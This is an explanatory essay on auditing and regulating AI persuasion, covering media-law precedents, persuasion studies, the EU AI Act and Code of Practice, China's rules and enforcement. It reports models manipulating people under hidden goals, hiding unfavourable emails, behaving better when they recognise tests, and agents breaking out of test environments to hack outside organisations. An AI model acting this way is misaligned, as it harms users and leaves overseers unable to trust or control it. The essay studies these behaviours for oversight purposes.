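No law seems to require a plurality of AI advisors yet. The nearest precedents come from media law, which has long tried to keep a single owner from dominating public opinion. German broadcasting law presumes that a company dominates opinion if its channels average 30% of viewers over a year. Such a company cannot acquire more channels and may have to sell some or give airtime to independent producers. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required EU countries to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence. The Act defines media services by their editorial responsibility for programmes or publications, so a private AI assistant is probably not one.

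A similar cap for AI would have to account for the model underlying each brand, because many companies build their assistants on someone else's model. Suppose that three of five brands use the same model and make identical errors, while the errors of every other pair have a correlation of 0.2. The average correlation is then 0.44, and the five brands are equivalent to 1.8 independent advisors, compared with 2.8 if every pair had a correlation of 0.2. A regulator could measure these correlations directly by asking every assistant the same questions.

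Another approach is to require balance within each outlet. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and, as Finke and Casper quote it, give an opportunity for "contrasting points of view". The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. AI companies don't need broadcast frequencies, so American courts would probably not allow a fairness doctrine for assistants.

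The EU's Digital Markets Act protects choice on the largest online platforms rather than regulating their content. It bans these platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from rivals, and Finke and Casper note that a 2026 proposal in California would do something similar. This ban wouldn't cover the assistant in the example, which favours its owner's public record rather than its owner's products.

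The same act can require a platform to offer users a choice between the main virtual assistants, but only if the European Commission has designated the platform's own assistant under the act. The first designations, in 2023, included search engines and browsers but no assistants. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rivals access to the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses. These rules make it easier to choose a different advisor but don't require anyone to consult more than one. A choice screen that appears once would also do little for someone whose assistant becomes slanted later.

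Governments could also fund an advisor, as many fund a public broadcaster. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with public weights and training data. Public funding removes the commercial motive for a slant but may add a political one. Anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a freely downloadable model, so its developer can't slant every copy with an update. Open weights don't guarantee a fair model, however. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, yet they had the second-largest bias in Finke and Casper's study.

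### When a government defines balance

A mandate may also let the state influence which viewpoints count. The United States has tried a mild version of this for the AI that its own agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Companies can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results.

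Much of this is reasonable, and the order cites a real failure, an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. But it also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the related concepts. Researchers and voters disagree about whether and how far these exist, so a rule that treats them as dogma isn't neutral. A later government could keep the rule and replace the list with its own opponents' ideas. The order applies only to federal purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public, but some may not want to maintain two versions.

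The order would also do little for the woman. An assistant that favoured its owner's record might count as neutral, because deference to a company isn't a partisan position.

A rule like this could even reduce plurality if it applied to every assistant. All companies would train their models towards the same official idea of balance, so the models' errors would become more alike, and the government's choice of that idea would determine which errors they shared. If this raised the correlation between five advisors' errors from 0.2 to 0.8, people would have the equivalent of 1.2 independent advisors instead of 2.8.

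Limits on ownership and rules on default choices are safer, because officials don't need to judge what any advisor tells people. But someone still has to decide which companies are independent and which assistants appear on a choice screen, and a government could use that discretion to favour friendly companies. Fixed criteria, such as the number of users and the measured correlation between advisors' errors, would make such favouritism harder to hide, provided that someone other than the government can repeat the measurements.

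## Auditing AI systems for persuasion

Several of the protections described so far depend on testing. Without it, a regulator can't tell whether an assistant favours its owner, whether a training method worked, or whether five advisors share the same errors. A persuasion audit is a structured test of whether and how often an AI system tries to change people's minds, and how well it succeeds. Some audits need only a computer and an afternoon, while others need thousands of paid participants.

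### Four things to measure

| What the audit measures | How | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness | Tell the system to argue for something and count how often it complies | What it does without being told |
| Propensity | Count the manipulative techniques in its replies | Whether the techniques work |
| Efficacy | Compare people who talked with it and people who did not | Whether honest or dishonest means changed their minds |
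| Drift | Ask the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers | Whether the answers influence anyone |

A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses to write terrorist propaganda may still omit its owner's failures from its answers, and one that persuades nobody may still make clumsy appeals to guilt.

### Willingness to persuade

In 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI found that many leading models would try to persuade another person to commit a serious crime, although leading models almost always refuse when someone asks directly for help with one. Its Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation gives a model a statement to argue for and a person's first reply, then records whether the model tries to persuade the person. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to recruitment for terrorism.

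In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in February on three newer models. On clearly harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried 35% of the time. On conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of the time.

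All three companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates matter less than how much they changed. Gemini Pro's rate rose and fell across successive versions with no overall trend. An audit of one version is therefore a poor guide to the next.

Willingness is a useful measure when the topic is terrorism, where a model should always refuse. It is less useful in the assistant example, because a good assistant should give the best case for letting the owner decide about the town's cameras if a user asks for it. The woman never asked for that case, so whether her assistant would make it on request is irrelevant.

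### Persuasion that nobody requested

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited how five models answer everyday questions in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and another model labelled the audited models' replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

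Of 7,657 labelled model replies, all but three contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same Reddit posts. The models' most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies. If giving reasons counts as persuasion, almost any useful answer will contain some. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive.

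The method is more useful for comparisons. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, from about a third of replies, and invitations to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. An auditor who saw such a shift after an update could reasonably suspect that the company had changed the assistant's instructions. The auditor would need a separate baseline for each subject, though, because the models used far more encouragement in conversations about mental health than elsewhere.

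Labelling single replies also can't reveal the slant in the assistant example, since each answer may look fair on its own.

### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. People rated their view on a question from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated their view again. The questions were about a national policy, how to divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two fictional food supplements to take.

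The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side and instructions not to deceive them. For another group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. The eight cues included guilt, fear and the others mentioned earlier, as well as maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user or on the user's own perception. The control group used no AI and turned over cards with short arguments, which also favoured one side.

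Another model checked the policy conversations for the cues. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way changed sides.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
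| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiments, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to how many people changed sides. They also made little difference to behaviour. After talking with the AI that had only a hidden goal, 39% of people agreed to sign a petition, compared with 40% when the AI was also instructed to manipulate and 34% after reading the cards. How often the AI replied manipulatively therefore did not predict how much it influenced people. This fits the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which supplying facts worked better than most other techniques.

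Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change them when it cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or maligned an out-group. But these are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting.

The exception was health, where people changed sides significantly more often when the model had instructions to manipulate. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused this. The AI with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, perhaps because safety training made the model cautious and repetitive about health, or because the cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The result of an efficacy test therefore depends on the comparison as well as the model,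 and a company that wanted a reassuring result could choose very persuasive cards.

The measure of efficacy also includes honest persuasion. Someone who moved money to the safe fund because Gemini explained the risk well counts the same as someone Gemini frightened into doing so. To find out how much of the effect was manipulation, an auditor would need another group of people to talk with a model that argued openly for the same side.

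Counting cues is less reliable in borderline cases. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. When experts labelled a few of the borderline cases, they agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance, and even less with ordinary raters. A regulator could base a rule on blatant cues, but a company could reasonably dispute a finding about subtle ones.

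### One test does not predict another

Results differed so much between finance, policy and health that Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in each high-stakes area where people will use it. A general assistant would therefore need testing in many areas.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that how models ranked for manipulation in one task barely predicted how they ranked in another. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios, in which the models had to bargain, debate, share a common fund, sell a product, sit on a committee or sort someone's email. For each of the first five tasks, they ranked the models by how often each one manipulated others. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relation. For example, the model that manipulated most often in debates did so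 least often in sales.

With only six models, each correlation is imprecise. But if some models were generally more manipulative than others, the average correlation would probably be well above zero. The single manipulation score per model that buyers and regulators would like could therefore be quite misleading.

### How many people an audit needs

Google's own report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model used manipulative techniques more than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study had too few participants for even this difference to be statistically significant.

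An auditor can calculate the necessary number in advance. Suppose that half the participants talk with the assistant and half don't, and that d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations (SD). The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

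The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| True effect | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation about basic income) | About 120 |
| 0.2 SD | About 390 |
| 0.17 SD (one slanted conversation about social media) | About 540 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert argument) | About 13,600 |

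The effects with descriptions come from the experiments by Velez and colleagues. An audit would need about 27,200 people to reliably detect the smallest of them for one question in one country. To cover three subjects in three countries, as Google DeepMind did, it would need about 245,000.

Auditors need fewer participants if they also measure opinions beforehand. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the number needed by 64%, from 13,600 to about 4,900 per group. A study of that size is affordable for a large AI company, but less so for a university. Every participant would also have to use the assistant for weeks.

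Finding out whether an update has made an assistant more persuasive is even harder. To detect a rise from 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations, an auditor would need about 17,400 people for each version, before any adjustment. Companies update their models too often for anyone to run a test this large every time.

A small audit can also be falsely reassuring. With 390 people per group, an auditor would have only about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, although an effect of that size could decide a close vote. A company could run this audit and truthfully report that it found no significant effect. Regulators should therefore require companies to report the largest effect their results can't rule out, as well as whether they found a significant one.

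### Asking the same questions every week

Checking an assistant's answers is much cheaper than measuring its effect on people. An auditor can ask it the same few hundred questions every week and compare the answers, without recruiting anyone.

This could work well for the assistant example. An auditor could ask about the owner's record in many wordings and count the good and bad decisions that the assistant mentions. In a fair selection, about 60% would be good, whereas 94% of the decisions the woman heard about were good. If the mentions are independent, the auditor needs about 12 of them to have an 80% chance of telling 94% from 60%, again at the 5% level. Detecting a much weaker slant, of 65%, would take about 740 mentions.

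An auditor who doesn't know the true record can still look for drift. To detect a rise from 60% to 65% between two weeks, the auditor would need about 1,500 mentions from each week, which a computer could collect in a few hours. A weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year, so it would be sensible to repeat the test after a suspicious result before accusing anyone.

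Short tests can miss problems that develop during a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA*, a 2026 benchmark for harmful chatbot behaviour, mainly scores replies to a user's first message. It also includes 229 real conversations in which the first reply was harmless and a problem appeared only later. These conversations had at most five turns, while one woman's have continued for a year.

### When every user gets different answers

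Fixed test questions work less well when the assistant adapts to each user. An auditor's new account has no history, so the assistant may give it balanced answers while giving slanted ones to a user whose history suggests she is worried about crime. An outside auditor could not test every possible history.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution. The researchers created 1,120 accounts on the social network X in November 2024 and had AI agents run them. Each agent played one of 14 characters, based on American census and opinion data, and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Several accounts shared each character and differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see, so the researchers could tell how these details affected the content X showed them.

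On average across all the accounts, the details made little difference to the posts that X showed. They did matter for particular characters, but their effects went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out, so an audit that reported only averages would have missed them.

An auditor could test an assistant with the method Morosini and colleagues used on a feed of posts. The auditor could use dozens of accounts to ask about work, health and schools for two months, as the woman does, and then about the town's cameras. Half of the accounts could include messages about living in a town where the owner wants a contract. If the assistant's answers to those accounts included fewer of the owner's failures than its answers to the rest, the auditor would have good evidence of targeting. This would cost more than asking fixed questions but much less than a trial with 27,200 people.

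Real conversations would be better evidence than simulated ones. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which shows that a company can run this kind of audit on transcripts it holds. Outside auditors would need the company's permission or a legal right of access, as well as safeguards for users' privacy.

### Simulated users, other countries and models that notice tests

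Many audits use a language model in place of the human user because this is cheap and exposes nobody to harm. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models for manipulation, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to play the user and to judge the replies. A simulated user has no values for an assistant to change, so such a test can measure how often a model attempts manipulation but not whether the manipulation changes people's values.

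Tests with simulated users may overstate how often a model tries to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated users and found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates are more than twice as high as with real people. The researchers think that real and simulated participants probably behave differently. The two conditions still ranked in the same order as with real people, so simulation may be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often real users encounter manipulation.

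Results from one country may not apply in another either. In the same study, Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, although fewer of them had become more convinced. British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 14 comparisons. An audit in the United States would therefore be a poor substitute for one in India, and perhaps even for one in Britain.

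Models can also recognise some tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use, which makes a good result less reassuring.

### Who has to audit

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

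The Commission's AI Office has enforced the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026. These duties include measures against harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate models itself, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises influence over several turns of conversation that people can't reasonably detect. This definition fits the assistant example better than the AI Act's ban on manipulation does, because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour and a company has to assess the risk before anyone has suffered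 significant harm. But if the assistant's slant emerged by accident, its owner could argue that the distortion was not strategic.

The Code also covers models rather than finished products. Developers have to consider how others will foreseeably use their models, but the Code does not normally bind a company that builds a slanted assistant on someone else's model.

Signatories must test their models and also have independent external evaluators test them. Evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must have adequate access, staff and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty days is enough to check answers to fixed questions or run a short experiment, but not to repeat an eight-week trial.

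Under one of two exceptions, a company does not need an external evaluator if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often, because few organisations can run large experiments on persuasion.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, or one released before the Code. The new model must score no higher on simple tests of capability, create no materially different risk, and have no known difference that increases the risk. These conditions make sense for biological weapons, where a less capable model is usually less dangerous, but less sense for manipulation, because a slanted assistant needs no more capability than a fair one. A company that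 never looked for a slant would also know of no relevant difference, so it could skip the external audit that might have found one.

Companies report their results to the AI Office before releasing a model. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition, the report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each test, and the company's standing instructions to the model. If no external evaluator took part, the company must explain which exception applied. For its most capable models, a company generally has to update the report every six months.

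The duty to disclose standing instructions could reveal that an owner had told its assistant to promote the company, but it would not reveal a slant that came from training. Companies must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may never see the results.

The Code does not prescribe specific tests for manipulation, and signatories are still working out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where they discussed realistic scenarios involving chatbots, apps and mass-produced content. Their choice will matter a lot because results on one test of manipulation predict little about results on another.

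### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The three leading companies have differed in how they treat persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm.

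Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models in October 2024, but set no threshold because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Its 2025 versions set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but still none for persuasion.

A rule against political campaigning restricts customers but does not commit a company to testing its own models before release, as a capability threshold would. The argument for leaving persuasion out of these frameworks is that they are meant for catastrophes, and no single conversation with a chatbot is catastrophic. All three companies have signed the EU's Code, so they have to assess manipulation for the European market whatever their frameworks require.

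None of the frameworks would do much to protect the woman in the assistant example. Even Google DeepMind's threshold is for severe harm from misuse, and an assistant that made its users somewhat more deferential to Google would probably not reach it.

### Auditing the assistant in the example

An audit of the woman's assistant could easily miss the problem. The assistant would refuse to recruit terrorists, and a fact-checker would find no errors in its answers. It would use none of the eight manipulative cues, so its propensity score would be zero.

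A test of efficacy might detect the slanted assistant's influence, but only if the auditor measured the right outcome. The owner could randomly give new users either the slanted assistant or a balanced one, and after a year ask both groups who should decide about public matters such as the cameras. If the slant changed users' answers by 0.2 SD, about 390 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Outsiders could run this trial only if they could build a balanced version, and they would have to let the slanted one influence people for a year, which an ethics committee might reasonably object to.

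Testing for omissions is more practical, and the email task used by Zaman and colleagues is a good template. An assistant sorted 20 messages for a product manager. The researchers gave it hidden instructions saying that messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. They then measured how much more often it hid important messages on that topic than on other topics. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four of the six models hid them over 25 percentage points more often, while Claude almost never did so under any instructions.

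An auditor could give the woman's assistant a file describing all 100 of its owner's decisions and ask for a summary, then do the same with another company's decisions. If the assistant left out many more failures from its owner's file, that would reveal the slant. A fair result would be less conclusive, because an assistant may summarise a file fairly and still be selective when it answers from memory. The auditor should therefore also ask ordinary questions from accounts with a history like the woman's.

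If the owner knew the audit questions, it could train the assistant to give balanced answers to them and leave the rest unchanged. An auditor would have to keep the questions secret, change them often and use accounts that the owner can't identify. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing an external evaluator's tests without permission, which helps if the company complies. Somebody also has to decide which 40 of the owner's decisions turned out badly, and the owner will probably list fewer.

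## Who is exempt from these laws and who enforces them

If an audit finds that the woman's assistant leaves out most of its owner's failures, whether anyone can make the owner stop depends on who the owner is. The European Union's rules are among the strictest, but they exempt armed forces and intelligence services, and many don't apply to unreleased models.

### Governments

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the article's current wording.

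There are good reasons to exempt military and national security systems from the EU's AI Act. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and armies may lawfully deceive an enemy in wartime. The exemption is also limited to systems used "exclusively" for these purposes. If a security service ordered a ministry to slant the answers of an assistant that citizens use for questions about taxes and schools, the Act would still apply because the assistant serves civilian purposes. But an intelligence service might escape the Act if it built a separate system to make its own citizens more deferential and called this national security.

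| Who uses the AI system | Does the AI Act apply? | Who could act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intelligence service, only for national security | No | Courts, under human rights law |
| A ministry or city, for ordinary services | Yes | A national regulator |
| An EU institution | Yes | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| A company, in a product for Europeans | Yes | The AI Office or a national regulator |
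| A company, for research before release | Mostly not | Disputed |

Public bodies also risk less than companies when they break the Act. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its own authorities. The Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for a practice that Article 5 bans, while the maximum for a large company is at least €35 million.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI treaty in May 2024 that countries outside Europe can also sign, as Euronews reported. States that join must take measures to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. This wording describes what the woman has lost better than the AI Act's test of distorted behaviour does. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities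 must still comply with human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty also has no court to hear complaints.

Human rights law matters most where AI rules do not apply. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life for national security only if the interference is lawful and necessary in a democratic society, and a court can check both conditions. The convention also lets states restrict how people act on their beliefs, but national security is not among the permitted reasons.

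The woman would find it hard to prove that a government had slanted her assistant. Victims of secret surveillance usually can't prove that they were watched, so in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let Zakharov, an editor, challenge Russia's phone-tapping laws without proving that anyone had tapped his phone. The court could apply the same reasoning to secret manipulation, though it does not seem to have done so yet. Zakharov waited nine years for his judgment, and Russia has since left the European Convention on Human Rights.

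A US federal statute forbids covert action intended to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media in the United States. It doesn't require proof that a citizen was harmed or changed their behaviour. An agency that secretly slanted an assistant for Americans would probably break this rule, but the rule does not protect people in other countries. Enforcement also depends on the intelligence committees of Congress, or someone inside the agency, discovering the violation.

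### China's rules on human-like AI

A state can restrict manipulation by companies and still prescribe values itself. China's rules on human-like AI services, which five government bodies published in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a human personality and offer the public sustained emotional interaction.

Some of China's rules are stricter than Europe's. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reports in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) that providers may not make it their goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Providers must send a reminder to people who use a service for more than two hours without a break, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). They also may not flatter users excessively or use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their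 rights and interests.

The same list of prohibitions starts with political content. Services may not generate content that harms the nation's security, honour or interests, or incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). A companion chatbot that criticised the government could therefore break the rules more clearly than one that praised it every day.

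The woman's assistant would probably fall outside these rules, which exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. China's broader rules on generative AI, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), would cover it. They require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal values. Promoting these values is also one of the stated purposes of the regulator's earlier rules on synthetic media, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022).

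If the owner in the example were the Chinese state, an assistant that mentioned all 40 of the state's bad decisions might face more legal risk than one that mentioned 2, in which case the law would encourage the slant rather than prevent it.

The rules may still protect people from companies. A lonely teenager benefits from a limit on emotional dependence whatever the government's motives. The rules changed products even before they took effect, when ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised human-like agents, as Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* in the *South China Morning Post*. Every government promotes some values, for instance in its schools. China's case is different because the state also restricts the speech of those who would argue against those values.

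China's 2023 rules also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Ethics rules from March 2026 may fill part of this gap. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they require expert review for certain high-risk AI activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

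In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Their staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did this, EU law would cover less of their work, because most of its duties for developers depend on a model's release.

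The duties for the most advanced models begin at different times:

1. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, or of learning that it will.
2. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, it then has four weeks to confirm its plan for managing risks, and must in any case do so at least two weeks before release. It also runs lighter tests during development.
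3. It must finish the full risk assessment, and send the AI Office a report, before release.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the second and third steps. A company that never releases the model never reaches the third step's deadline. Models released before August 2025 are also temporarily exempt, since their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

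The Act's preamble adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely internally, provided that the use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Both conditions are open to interpretation. Suppose the assistant's owner used an unreleased model to predict which true facts would make users most deferential, and trained the public assistant on the results. A regulator could argue that the internal model had become essential to a product and that it affected users' rights.

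The regulator would first have to learn about the internal model. Anyone can question the public assistant, but only the owner's staff can see how the company uses the internal one, and the owner could use that model to persuade them that the slant was harmless. The ban on manipulation covers a company's use of its own system in the EU, and systems abroad whose output people use there. It would not cover an internal system that influenced only staff in California.

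California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is one of the few laws that deal with internal use. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, so the owner's manipulation of values would not qualify.

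The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. There is a strong case for this exemption because researchers have to build manipulative systems to learn how well they work, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the *Science* study. Regulating each such system as a product would discourage the research that audits and warnings depend on.

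The Commission's first major enforcement case may decide how far this exemption goes. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked four outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's work told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission's view prevails, it will have more power over unreleased models, including ones that could help an owner manipulate people.

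### The AI Office

The AI Office, which has enforced the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the office's remit also includes banned practices. National regulators handle many other cases, but by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point for their regulators.

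The European Commission's AI Office is small for this job. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The EU was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), though these counts may overlap. A team of this size could ask dozens of assistants the same questions every week, but it would need a lot of outside help to run an experiment with 27,200 participants on each of them.

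It therefore depends on other people to tell it where to look. The public can use the complaint tool, companies that build on others' models have a separate channel, and people who work with AI developers can report wrongdoing confidentially. Confidential reporting is probably the most useful for the assistant example, because an engineer who had seen an instruction to favour the owner could report it in an afternoon, while an outside auditor might need months to infer it. It would not help if the slant emerged from training and nobody noticed.

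The hacking cases show why such channels are needed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. If a company had slanted its assistant, it would presumably not disclose that in a blog post.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about the hacking incidents, but it judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).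 Formal proceedings may open in December or January. None of this concerns manipulation, although the office's questions about outside evaluators and monitoring would also be useful in a manipulation case.

### What a fine would cost

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine for breaking the ban on manipulation is

0.07 × $50 billion = $3.5 billion.

If the company failed only in its duties as a model developer, for instance by not assessing manipulation as a systemic risk, the maximum fine is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in August. For this company, 3% comes to $1.5 billion.

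Anthropic is a useful comparison because its finances are public. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Its reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters, so it would reach $50 billion for the year if fourth-quarter revenue matched the third quarter's.

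A fine of $3.5 billion would hurt Anthropic, even if it would not change the company's plans. It would be about six times the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. It would be only about 0.4% of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments, but the company will spend that money over a number of years, mostly on computing and infrastructure that it expects to earn money from, while a fine would bring no return.

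A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company expects to gain. With a 10% chance, a $3.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $350 million. An owner who expected to earn $500 million from more loyal users would still profit. An owner who wanted political influence might disregard the financial cost entirely.

The other weakness is that the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, which is well below current turnover for companies that grow this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it earned about that much in every quarter of 2025, its turnover was about $5.6 billion, and the highest possible fine in 2026 would be about $400 million.

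### Exclusion from the market

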